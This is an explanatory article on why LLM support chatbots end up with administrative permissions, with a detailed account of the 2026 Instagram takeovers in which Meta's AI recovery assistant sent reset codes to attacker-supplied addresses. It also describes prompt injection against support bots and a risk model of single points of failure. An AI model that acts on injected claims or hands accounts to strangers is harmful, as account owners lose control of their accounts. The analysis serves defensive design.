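# Administrative permissions for AI support chatbots, and least privilege for LLM agents

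## How a support chatbot comes to hold administrative permissions

A support chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers, usually in a chat window on its website or app. Newer ones run on a large language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. On its own, the model can only explain things, such as where to find the "Forgot password" button. Some companies have connected the model to software that changes accounts. When Meta (2026) announced the worldwide release of its AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram, it listed password updates among the problems the assistant handles. Meta also promises on its *Customer support* page that the assistant can "take action for you directly". In April and May 2026, attackers used Meta's AI recovery tool to obtain password reset links for Instagram accounts they did not own.

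A language model with such connections, together with the software that carries out the actions it requests, is an LLM agent. Each function it can request is a tool. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools in a loop on a person's behalf. An administrative permission is authority to change other people's accounts, such as by resetting their passwords or replacing their email addresses. Customers need authority only over their own accounts, but a support desk needs some authority over all of them, and a chatbot that does the desk's work tends to get the same authority.

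### From the chat window to the account system and back

Suppose a customer, Ana, types "I cannot log in". The company's server assembles the model's input: the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and a list of tools with the arguments each one takes. One tool might be `send_reset_link`, which takes a username and an email address. The model's first output will probably be a question about her username. After Ana answers, the next output may be a structured request to run `send_reset_link` with the username `ana_r` and the email address she typed.

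Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own and that other code performs the operation, so a tool call alone does not change the account. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps. The application sends the model a request with the available tools, receives a tool call, executes code using the call's contents, sends the output back to the model, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. Permissions matter at the third step because that is when a program accesses something outside the conversation.

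The function behind `send_reset_link` contacts the account system, which holds every customer's login details. The account system accepts requests only from authorized programs, so the function attaches a credential, typically a secret key that the company issued to the chatbot. The key belongs to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. The account system checks the key, confirms that this service account may issue reset links, emails the link and returns a short result such as "sent". The application adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the sentence Ana reads.

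Nobody has identified the person at the chat window, but the request reaches the account system under the chatbot's service account, which has a valid key. Ana's username is passed along only as an argument, a string that anyone could have typed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, see this separation of identities as the main difference from older software. A conventional application ties its permission check to a logged-in user, whereas with an agent the person who asks, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the key and the service that receives the request may all be different parties.

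### Who is asking, and what they may have done

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Ana authenticates when she enters her password, or a code sent to a phone number the company already had on record. Authorization determines whether that requester may have a particular action done to a particular object. Once logged in, Ana may change the email address on her own account but not on her neighbour's. Surapani and colleagues warn against treating authentication as if it supplied authorization. A service can identify exactly which agent sent a request but be unable to determine whether that agent may carry it out for a given person, as with the account system in Ana's case.

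The principal is the person or program on whose authority an action happens. Ana is the principal when she edits her own profile, and the company is the principal when its fraud team freezes her account. It is less clear who the principal is for the reset link, because Ana requested it but the chatbot's key supplied the permission.

Companies usually grant permissions in bundles called roles, each attached to a job. Everyone in "front-line support" may view orders and send reset links, for example, while a "fraud analyst" may also freeze accounts. The scope of a permission is its stated limits, such as the action it allows, the object it applies to and how long it lasts. "Send one reset link, for `ana_r`, within the next ten minutes" is a narrow scope, while "manage accounts" is a very wide one. In practice, scopes are often coarse. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a standard permission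 to send email that doesn't specify the recipient or the purpose.

A super-user permission is authority to act on any account, regardless of who is asking, even if it covers just one kind of action. For example, a service account that can only reset passwords has super-user permission over resets if it can reset anyone's password.

### Four places to refuse

Someone else could type the same sentence with Ana's username and his own email address. The company could stop him at four points.

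The operator can instruct the model to send a link only to people who have proved who they are. This is the easiest measure to add, and the weakest. The model receives both the rule and the user's messages as text, which leaves it open to prompt injection, where text in a model's input makes it depart from its operator's instructions. At a support desk, that text might be a false claim that the customer has already passed verification, either typed into the chat or contained in a screenshot or old support ticket that the model reads. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that training or instructing a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee. They use the example of a gatekeeper that correctly denies access 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a person who opened a hundred chats would get through at least once with probability 1 −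 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The tool's own code comes next. It is an ordinary function, and if a programmer wrote a rule into it, it will apply that rule the same way every time. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, a commentary from June 2026, sketches two versions of a function that changes a recovery address. The first takes an account and a new address and makes the change, so the only authorization is the ability to call the function. The second also takes the principal, which comes from the login session and not from the chat, and stops unless that principal owns the account.

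A company can also install a policy enforcer between the model and the tools. This is ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call. It can apply one rule to every tool, including tools added later, and it can use facts from outside the conversation, such as whether the customer has logged in or how many resets the same device has requested in the past hour. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's output as one input to this decision, so the model can propose a reset, but the enforcer decides whether to allow it.

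The account system comes last. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of security risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends placing authorization in such downstream systems instead of relying on a model to decide. The advice is sound, but it works only if the request contains the information the account system needs to apply its rules. If the request contains only a valid username, a well-formed email address and a key with super-user permission, the system has no grounds to refuse it and cannot distinguish the stranger's request from Ana's.

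### Account recovery as an exception to login

For most support requests, the company can simply require the customer to log in before the chatbot does anything. Crow and Rowan (2021), in *Managing Identity in Customer Service Operations*, recommend this wherever the support channel is inside the company's own application. Ana, however, is writing because she cannot log in, and the ownership check in the Stack Overflow sketch would reject both her and the impostor. To help her, the company has to act on an account for someone it has not authenticated in the normal way.

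The digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, define account recovery as the process for a person who has lost control of the authenticators (passwords, phones, security keys) needed to log in at the required level. Under this definition, a customer who has forgotten her password but can still authenticate another way is adding a new authenticator, not recovering her account, so the company can first require her to authenticate that other way. A chatbot that treats every "I cannot log in" as a recovery case therefore skips a check that some of those customers could have passed.

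For the rest, NIST recognises four general methods of account recovery. The customer may present a recovery code that she saved earlier, or one that the company sends to a recovery address already on the account. A trusted contact whom she named in advance may receive a code for her. Or she may repeat part of the identity check she completed when she enrolled; if she never completed one, she must use one of the other methods. All four depend on something the company established before she asked for help. A code sent to an email address that first appears in the chat proves only that the person in the chat can read that mailbox.

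NIST also permits a service to add its own method if the service bases it on a risk analysis and documents it. NIST's example is interaction with a support agent.

A successful recovery also differs from an ordinary login because it replaces the account's proof of identity. If the stranger obtains the reset link and chooses a new password, he will pass every later login check as Ana, and Ana's own password will fail. Crow and Rowan add that an email address or phone number that can be used for recovery is itself a credential, so even a tool that only updates email addresses can give someone else control of an account.

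Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, concludes from this that recovery must be at least as secure as the login it stands in for, because otherwise people will use it instead of the login. Saxe did this himself with an online portal for his family's shares. He never remembered the password, so each year he used recovery to get in and collect the tax forms, giving his mother-in-law's maiden name and his wife's date of birth. The portal didn't make him set a new password or notify the account holder.

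The requirement is hard to meet for customers who have lost their password, devices and backup codes. Crow and Rowan write that a company must accept either that some rightful owners will never get back in or that its security will be weaker. According to Saxe, Reddit chose the first option, so these users lose their accounts permanently. A company that opens a support channel for them has usually accepted weaker security.

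### Why companies grant broad access anyway

Some companies give chatbots broad authority, even though a mistaken recovery can leave a customer without their account. OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes a common example, in which a tool built to serve one user connects to the system behind it through "a generic high-privileged identity". OWASP (2026) has since revised its list, drawing on what it describes as thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency now ranks third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

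Convenience probably explains a good deal of it. A developer who uses one general key asks one team for access, stores one secret and writes one connection. Separate keys for separate actions multiply that work, and a key good for a single customer needs a further service to issue it on the spot, after checking who the customer is. This is reasoning from how such systems fit together, not a measured finding, but Crow and Rowan report the same economy among human staff. Companies let support workers log in as the customer, they write, because that is simpler than building proper tools for the job. (Their article rests on professional experience, and they ask for more rigorous study.)

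Support requests are also hard to predict. "I cannot log in" may mean a forgotten password, a lost phone, a dead email address, a suspension or a theft, and each calls for a different action. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents do not know in advance which tool or object a task will require, which makes authority granted beforehand a poor fit. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly note that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, while an agent's needs become known only when someone states a task. Neither paper takes this as a reason for broad access, but a company that wants its chatbot to resolve every case, and cannot grant authority case by case, has to grant broad permissions at the start. Human support desks face a similar problem. Crow and Rowan call the practice of extending workers' privileges so that they can resolve every problem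 at first contact "a recipe for overprovisioning". The excess also tends to grow, as workers collect new permissions and administrators lose track of which ones they could safely remove. An agent's access can grow with even less notice because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, adding a tool to its list widens what it can do without a new release of its code.

A chatbot can also acquire administrative permissions through existing staff tools. In *The importance of hardening customer support tools against cyberattacks*, Dani, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, notes that support workers need powerful tools, including ones that unlock accounts, and that organisations sometimes hold support to a lower security standard because they regard it as an auxiliary function. The interface behind such a staff console already performs every action a chatbot might need, so the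 obvious shortcut is to connect the model to it, which also gives the model the console's permissions.

A chatbot that takes over a support worker's permissions does not take over the worker's judgment. Stack Overflow's commentary argues that much real-world authorization was simply an employee finding a request odd and refusing it. This is partly right, but it overstates how reliable employees are. Crow and Rowan consider support workers especially vulnerable to manipulation because they deal directly with the public, hold sensitive privileges and often have performance targets that reward keeping customers happy. They cite the 2020 Twitter breach as proof of how much damage support tools can do when misused. The permissions that companies now give chatbots were already too broad for some of the workers who held them.

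## The Instagram account takeovers of April and May 2026

Attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI recovery tool for about six weeks. The fullest official report is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June from a company lawyer to Nebraska's attorney general. Press reports add what the attackers typed and whom they targeted. Most of that detail comes from videos and messages that attackers posted on Telegram, so it is better evidence of what happened in the chat than of what happened inside Meta's systems.

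### What Meta had launched

Meta had good reason to want faster account recovery. In March 2024, state attorneys general wrote to the company about the number of people losing accounts to hackers. According to their *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024), the New York attorney general's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, 783 in 2023, and 128 in January 2024 alone. One user complained that Meta did not answer letters or help centre forms.

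In December 2025, Meta announced in *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also announced better recognition of users' devices and "familiar locations", and an optional selfie video as proof of identity. Meta claimed that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada, but it published no underlying counts for either claim. Both figures cover a period before the assistant's general release, so they are not evidence of its safety.

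Meta released the assistant worldwide on 19 March 2026. It wrote that the assistant typically replied in under five seconds, and that help for people who could not log in would start with "select cases in the US and Canada". The assistant could take actions such as resetting passwords directly on Facebook, and would be able to do so on Instagram "in the future".

It is hard to tell exactly which product failed. In its letter, Meta says the attackers used High Touch Support (HTS), which it describes as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of Instagram. The letter does not name the Meta AI support assistant, although the attackers' videos show it. The assistant was probably the chat window through which people reached HTS, but Meta has not explained how the two are connected.

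Some reports also applied Meta's promises about other AI systems to the support chatbot. *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (Help Net Security, 2026) quoted the company's March statement that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems". *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* (The Decoder) said that Meta had pitched the AI as a defence against account takeovers. Both passages come from the announcement's section on content enforcement, which covers separate systems for finding scams and other violations. Meta did claim that one of those systems had prevented a takeover after detecting a new login location, a changed password and edits to the profile. It has not said whether that system flagged any of the takeovers that began in April.

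### How the attackers obtained a reset link

Krebs on Security (2026), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, described one of the Telegram videos on 1 June. The attacker used a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, to seem close to the target's usual home town. After starting a password reset, the attacker opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. The attacker did not need the owner's password, mailbox or phone, and did not need to break into Meta's servers.

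Engadget, in *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), took the attackers' use of a VPN as a sign that the chatbot relied on the requester's location. That would fit Meta's remarks about familiar locations. Location would be poor proof of identity, though, since many people know where a public figure lives. A simpler possibility is that attackers abroad had to appear to be in the US or Canada to be offered the chat at all. Meta has not said what part location played.

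The Decoder relayed a claim that Meta's automated identity check sometimes also required a selfie video, which attackers reportedly faked with AI-generated clips based on the victim's public photos. The claim comes from The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026), a blog post behind much of the early coverage. Meta does not mention this in its letter, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

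Meta's description of the attack is narrower than the one in the press. According to Meta, a locked-out user could ask HTS to send a reset link and supply an email address. The system should have rejected the request if that address didn't match the one on file, but it sent the link to the supplied address anyway. Press reports also describe the assistant linking a new address to the account, which Meta does not mention. The difference matters because a linked address would let an attacker start another recovery later, whereas a reset link gives only one chance to reset the password. Meta did advise affected users to check for recent changes to their email addresses and phone numbers, but an attacker who had already logged in could have made those changes without the tool.

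### How many accounts, and whose

The total of 20,225 people, 30 of whom lived in Maine, comes from a form that Meta submitted to the Office of the Maine Attorney General (*Data Breach Notices*, 2026). Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later.

Reporters disagreed about whether the total was a minimum or a maximum. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, in the newsletter this week in security, said Meta had notified "at least 20,225 people". *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (The Decoder, 2026) also used "at least", but added that Meta called the figure an upper bound. Meta used the words "upper bound" in its Nebraska letter, but about the 37 users in that state. It had counted people whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an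 unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta wrote that some of those logins may have come from the rightful owners.

If Meta counted the same way everywhere, attackers entered at most 20,225 accounts. More reset links than that may have gone to the wrong people, because the count would exclude any account where an attacker changed the password but could not then log in.

Maine's form also doesn't specify whether the total is for the United States or the world. *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (ClaimDepot, 2026) places all the affected users in the US, but the state figures make this doubtful. Maine and Nebraska together have about 3.4 million inhabitants and reported 67 affected users, or about 20 per million. At that rate, the US, with 340 million people, would have about 6,700 affected users, a third of the total. Either attackers hit other states much harder,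 which is possible if owners of valuable accounts cluster in a few of them, or many of the victims lived abroad.

California's records provide only a loose check. They include Meta's notice to users, and the state's Attorney General requires a sample of any breach notice sent to more than 500 residents. This suggests that more than 500 Californians were victims, but even the rate in Maine and Nebraska would imply nearly 800 in a state of 39 million.

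The best-known accounts in press reports belonged to the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Both briefly displayed pro-Iranian images and messages. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* also lists the cosmetics chain Sephora. The evidence connecting these accounts to the recovery tool is mostly the timing and the attackers' claims. Engadget reported that Meta had confirmed the Obama White House hack to TMZ but gave no details of the method. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone disputed allegations that its AI had helped hackers take over world leaders' accounts, according to a BBC report relayed in Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts*. The connection is still plausible, because the Telegram account that posted the video also linked to screenshots of the defaced pages.

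Other attackers wanted usernames to sell. Short names and common words are scarce on Instagram, and buyers pay for them on grey markets. The hackers covered by Krebs on Security put the resale value of the names they had taken at more than half a million dollars. The Decoder reported a combined market value of over $1 million for two names, but neither figure comes from an actual sale.

Anyone who entered an account could read its direct messages and see its owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what information, if any, the attackers had accessed. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), dated 12 June, Meta warned users that an intruder might also have reached connected Facebook or Threads accounts. One wrongly addressed link could therefore cause damage on services outside the recovery tool's scope.

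### Meta's explanation of the cause

Meta wrote to Nebraska that the tool "itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed "a bug in a separate code path" for the failure to compare the two email addresses. In Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*, a spokesperson similarly said that some internal backend checks had failed, but "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

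On this account, the fault lay in ordinary software that ran after the chat. Meta had meant to put the decisive check where a persuasive message could not affect it, and the check did not work. Attackers then had no need to trick the model, since a plain request containing the wrong address was enough. (The Decoder called the case both a confused deputy attack and a prompt injection, labels that depend partly on whether Meta's account is right.)

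The explanation is believable, but it doesn't make clear what "the tool" includes. Meta says at the start of the letter that the vulnerability was in HTS, but a few lines later it describes HTS as a support tool and says the tool worked properly. One of its immediate measures was to disable the tool, which removed "the vulnerable code path from production". The faulty code may have been a separate module, but turning off the tool evidently took it out of use. In the notice to users a week later, Meta blamed "a bug in our account recovery system" and did not mention AI.

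In its immediate response, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links that the faulty path had generated. It also required anyone trying to access a potentially affected account to authenticate at a security checkpoint first, and told affected users to choose new passwords.

The letter also says that Meta would fix the check before relaunching the tool, so that the system verified an email address against existing account information before starting a reset, and that it was reviewing similar recovery flows across its platforms. The first of these longer-term measures would have stopped the attack Meta describes, but neither involves reducing what the tool is permitted to do. This is only weak evidence that Meta left the tool's permissions unchanged, since a breach letter is a short legal document and the company may have changed them without telling a state attorney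 general.

Meta has not published the tool's permissions in its letter, its user notice or its product pages. Commentators have only inferred that the chatbot had super-user permission. The Decoder, following The CyberSec Guru, said the assistant had more privileges than its users and had "write access" to password resets and to the link between an account and its email address.

Meta's documents support part of that inference. Its systems sent reset links for thousands of accounts to people who did not own them, so some component must have had authority to issue a link for any of those accounts, regardless of who asked. The documents do not identify that component. HTS may have held a credential that could reset any account, or it may have passed each request to a recovery service that held the authority and was supposed to decide whether to issue a link. Meta's mention of a separate code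 path fits the second arrangement slightly better, but the letter is too brief to rule out the first.

### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof at login in addition to the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. The CyberSec Guru reported in its headline that hackers had "bypassed 2FA". The Decoder wrote that they had bypassed it entirely, and Engadget attributed a similar claim to security researchers. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote instead that changing the account's email address allowed the attackers to complete the second step themselves.

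Meta told Nebraska that an attacker who had reset a password could log in if the owner had not enabled 2FA. The hackers who released the video also said that their method had failed against every account with multi-factor authentication, which includes 2FA, according to Krebs on Security. The site reported that even a code sent by text message, the weakest kind Instagram offers, would probably have blocked them.

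This second version is more likely to be right. Meta had an interest in making the breach look small, but its description matches that of the hackers, who had no obvious reason to invent a limit to the method they were showing off. The assistant sent a one-time code to whatever address the attacker supplied, and a viewer of the video could easily have mistaken this code for the second factor, which could account for the other reports.

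Meta counted only accounts without 2FA as victims, so its total can't settle the dispute over whether attackers also entered accounts that used it.

Attackers may have changed passwords even on accounts protected by 2FA. Meta describes the reset as happening before the login, so 2FA would presumably have blocked an attacker only after the password had changed. Tangermann quotes a post by Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, who found that her Instagram password had changed without her knowledge. She could not tell whether the cause was a hacking attempt or a fault in Meta's account software, so her case shows only what such an attempt might look like to the owner.

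### When the abuse began and ended

Meta notified users that the bug may have let someone into their accounts between 17 April and 31 May. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, placed the first mention in late March, within days of the assistant's worldwide release.

Both could be true. People may have discussed a weakness before anyone used it successfully, or the earliest cases may be missing from Meta's records. Meta has not said whether 17 April was the day the bug entered the code or the day of the first fraudulent reset it could find. If it was the latter, the 44-day window is a minimum.

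The end date is also in dispute. The Decoder reported that the wave of high-profile takeovers began on Friday 29 May and that Meta disabled the vulnerable functions that evening. Meta told Nebraska that it discovered the vulnerability on Sunday 31 May and shut down the tool the same day. Krebs on Security also reported that the method was spreading across several Telegram channels on 31 May, and Stone announced on 1 June that the issue was resolved. Meta's date is better supported because the company gave it in formal reports to state officials. But if Meta did release an emergency fix on the Friday, it knew of the problem two days earlier than it reported.

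Some users said that takeovers were still happening in the first week of June, according to *this week in security*. The Decoder mentioned a possible second method that used Facebook's recovery process. The CyberSec Guru had reported that this method was circulating and unpatched. Meta's letter covers only the Instagram vulnerability, so it neither confirms nor rules out the second method.

It is also unclear when Meta repaired the check itself, as opposed to turning off the tool. On 5 June the company wrote that it "will fix" the check before any relaunch. At about the same time, its spokesperson told Gizmodo that Meta had already addressed the underlying cause, and the notice of 12 June lists the bug as fixed. Meta may have finished the repair within that week, or it may have called the bug "fixed" because nobody could reach it with the tool off.

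### What followed

Victims had trouble getting help during the takeovers. Users who had lost accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. The Decoder, citing The CyberSec Guru, reported that Meta's manual review of a disputed account took days, by which time the thieves had resold the username. Meta's spokesperson later told Gizmodo that the company had restored people's access. Maine's listing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, nearly three weeks after the discovery, and Meta offered them no identity theft protection.

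Meta does not appear to have announced a relaunch of HTS by late 2026. In September, its product page still advertised the AI support assistant as a way to reset passwords, change contact information and regain access to an account. The page also still described a rollout to logged-out users that had begun with select cases in the US and Canada, and it did not mention HTS or the takeovers. Meta did expand AI support elsewhere. In August, Lieberman (2026) announced in *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* that a different assistant had become the main support channel for developers who build on Meta's platforms.

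The takeovers led to breach notifications, but no lawsuit or regulatory penalty appears to have followed. Two other legal cases involving Meta are easy to confuse with the takeovers. One is a class action by users locked out of hacked Facebook accounts, which Meta asked a federal judge to dismiss in April 2026, before it had discovered the flaw. Meta argued that its terms do not guarantee access to an account, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). It might well make the same argument against Instagram users who sued over the recovery tool. The other case is a proposed $17 billion settlement with 51 attorneys general over features that allegedly drive compulsive use of Instagram and Facebook. The California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

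Meta also seems not to have published a technical post-mortem or any results from its review of similar recovery flows, so outside engineers cannot tell how the faulty check got into production or whether Meta's other recovery tools had the same flaw.

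## Why broad access can make a chatbot a single point of failure

By Meta's account, one missing comparison between two email addresses let strangers into Instagram accounts for about six weeks. Engineers call a component like that comparison a single point of failure. The term usually refers to equipment that stops working. SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from a data storage industry body, defines it as one component or path whose failure would make the system inoperable. In security, a component can also fail by doing the wrong thing while it keeps running, so the term here means a component whose failure alone is enough to defeat the protection of the whole system.

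The two meanings of "single point of failure" call for different fixes. A company worried about outages can install a second chatbot that takes over if the first crashes. That doesn't protect the accounts, and may make them slightly less safe, because an attacker has two programs to try. The accounts are safer only if a second component must approve a change before it goes through.

The reach of a component is the set of accounts and actions exposed if it fails completely. Engineers who run large computing services usually call this its "blast radius". Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, describes limiting it in space, by dividing a service into isolated cells, and in time, by recovering quickly. In the slides for the same talk, Tang starts from the ways a service can fail and works out the worst impact of each. For a chatbot, that means working out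 what an attacker could do with its key, regardless of how the chatbot normally uses it.

A component can be a single point of failure even if it is reliable and rarely attacked. An administrator's console that can reset any password without anyone else's approval is one, even if an engineer uses it only twice a year and it has never failed or come under attack. Its clean record is little evidence of how risky it is. Frequent errors or attacks also don't make a component a single point of failure. A chatbot may give the wrong opening hours in a tenth of its chats, but no account depends on it. A login page may receive millions of guessed passwords a day, but each correct guess opens only one account.

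### From broad access to a single point of failure

The argument against broad access has three premises:

1. The chatbot can change any account.
2. Its behaviour can be wrong, or the person talking to it can influence it.
3. Nothing independent checks the change.

Therefore, one fault in the chatbot exposes every account. The number of accounts attackers actually take over depends on how often they try and how soon someone notices.

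If the chatbot can change only the account of the customer who has logged in, a fault can harm only that customer. A company could also divide its accounts among ten cells, each with its own chatbot and key, so that a stolen key would open only a tenth of the accounts. But if every cell ran the same code, a bug in that code would still expose all the accounts.

Broad access lets a chatbot do harm through the chat if it makes a mistake or someone misleads it, and no company can rule this out with a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that engineers can formally verify security properties of traditional software, but cannot prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. Attackers can also search systematically for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. The researchers describe provable defences built on a language model as "perhaps impossible". Ordinary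 code can also fail, as Meta said it did in its breach, so replacing the model with such code would not make the chatbot infallible.

With an independent check, two things have to fail before an account is lost. Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle separation of privilege in their 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes their reasoning that if different people or programs hold two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to get in. The check has to use something the requester did not supply and keep working when the chatbot fails. A second language model that reads the same transcript would meet neither condition very well. Meta's comparison with the address on file would have met both if it had worked.

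### How many accounts a fault could cost

A simple model puts rough sizes on these effects. Let a be the number of fraudulent attempts per day, p the chance that one of them wrongly succeeds, d the number of days until the company detects and stops the abuse, and R the reach in accounts. The expected number of takeovers is then about

a × p × d, up to a maximum of R.

Below that maximum, adding an independent second check that fails with probability q multiplies the result by q. The formula slightly overcounts because an attacker may succeed twice against the same account.

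The figures below are invented. They describe a service with one million accounts and a chatbot that can reset any account's password.

| Situation | Attempts per day | Chance of success | Days until detection | Second check | Expected takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes | 300 | 1% | 30 | None | 90 |
| Occasional mistakes | 300 | 1% | 30 | Fails 5% of the time | 4.5 |
| Complete fault | 300 | 100% | 30 | None | 9,000 |
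| Complete fault | 300 | 100% | 30 | Fails 5% of the time | 450 |
| Complete fault, caught early | 300 | 100% | 1 | None | 300 |
| Complete fault, scripted attack | 50,000 | 100% | 30 | None | 1,000,000 (the maximum) |

Reach affects only the last row. It matters when a fault lets every request through and attackers have automated their requests. These two conditions tend to occur together because people share a method once it works, as they did on Telegram in the Instagram case. In ordinary months, the number of attempts and the error rate keep losses far below the maximum, so a company that judges its chatbot by those months could easily conclude that reach hardly matters.

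An average can hide this risk. Suppose each takeover attempt on one service independently has a 1% chance of success, while another service has a 1% chance of a bug that lets every attempt through. With 300 attempts a day for 30 days, both can expect 90 takeovers. The first will nearly always lose between 60 and 120 accounts, while the second has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing 9,000. A single point of failure is more like the second service, where a long period without takeovers would falsely reassure managers.

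Multiplying by q is correct only if the second check fails independently of the chatbot. Suppose that in a share s of the wrongful successes, whatever misled the chatbot also defeats the check. For example, both might read the same corrupted customer record. The check's failure rate is then s + (1 − s) × q. With s at 10% and q at 5%, the rate is 14.5%, so the 90 takeovers fall to about 13 instead of 4.5. Even a check that otherwise never failed would leave 9 takeovers. Past a certain point, the company gains more by making the two checks more independent than by improving either one.

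Attackers also choose their targets, which violates the assumption in another way. If multi-factor authentication did stop the Instagram attackers, as they said, q was close to zero for accounts that used it and 100% for the rest. An average across all users would have been wrong for both groups, and attackers could concentrate on the unprotected accounts.

### Human support staff hold the same power

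One objection is that companies gave support workers this power long before chatbots. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs quoted by Krebs on Security, considers AI bots as eager to help and as easy to trick as human staff. *Asking for Passwords* (Schneier, 2007) relayed an official test of the US tax agency in which 61 of 102 employees who received a call gave their username and changed their password to one the caller suggested. However, these employees did not work on a help desk and were giving away only their own accounts.

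Help desks held up better in a Dutch study, *Domijn* (van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij, 2026), which tested ten popular companies that sell .nl domain names. Whoever controls an organisation's domain can redirect its website and receive its email, including password reset messages. The researchers registered their own domains, then phoned as a customer whose reset email had not arrived. The caller knew the domain, the holder's name and the email address on the account, and tried to get a password over the phone or have the email sent to a different address, which is almost the same request that Meta's tool granted.

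They phoned four desks, which served five of the ten companies. The other five had no phone support or asked for identity documents. None of the four desks gave the caller access. One could do nothing without a customer number, and another told the caller to ring back from the phone number on file. The other two asked for a copy of an identity card by email. One of these wanted everything except the name blacked out, which would make the copy easy to forge. None of the companies alerted the account holder to the attempt.

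The result is encouraging, but four desks are too few to estimate a failure rate. If desks gave in on one call in five, all four would still refuse about 41% of the time. Van Hove and colleagues did not look for the most persuasive story, and they regard the Dutch market as a probable best case. They contrast their result with a 2017 study by Chung and colleagues, in which callers could arrange a lot by phone.

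Clorox alleges a much worse outcome in a lawsuit it filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that had run its IT help desk for over a decade. Clorox's rules required help-desk workers to verify callers with an identity tool called MyID or, if that was unavailable, to ask for a manager's name and the account username. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a caller posing as an employee obtained new passwords for two systems and had a multi-factor login reset. In further calls that day, the caller allegedly had the same login reset again, obtained another password reset, and had the phone number for text-message codes changed. Clorox says nobody verified the caller's identity at any point. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*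 (2025) quotes a worker's reply to a caller who had no password: "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you OK?"

The intruder allegedly used this first account to gather information about the company, then repeated the trick with the account of someone in IT security, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline, and it claims $380 million in damages. If its description is accurate, multi-factor authentication gave no independent protection against these calls, because the same desk could reset both the password and the second factor. The rules were also not very strict, since a well-prepared caller could probably have found out a manager's name.

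These remain allegations. Cognizant told The Record that it provided a narrow help desk service, performed it reasonably, and did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). According to *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Hunton, the court treated password and multi-factor resets as critical security functions rather than low-level administrative tasks. The ruling does not establish what happened on the calls, because at that stage a judge considers whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

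A human support desk that can reset any account without an independent check is therefore also a single point of failure. This gives companies a reason to narrow the desk's permissions, but it doesn't make it safe to give a chatbot the same permissions.

### What automation changes

Automation's main effect is to increase the number of attempts an attacker can make. A support desk with 20 workers, each taking ten-minute calls for eight hours, can handle 960 calls a day, including fraudulent ones. When all the workers are busy, attackers have to wait on hold. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, and an attacker can open them all with a script unless the operator sets a limit.

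At the Dutch companies, people and software performed differently on this point. Van Hove and colleagues also tested whether someone who already had a customer's password could guess the six-digit login code, by sending each company 100 guesses in quick succession. Two companies blocked further guesses on the account. Three blocked only the sender's internet address, and the researchers got round this by changing address. The other five set no limit, though the phone desks at four of them had turned the caller away. Assuming 100 guesses a second and three valid codes in a million at any moment, the researchers put the chance of a correct guess within an hour at about 55%, but those inputs give about 66%.

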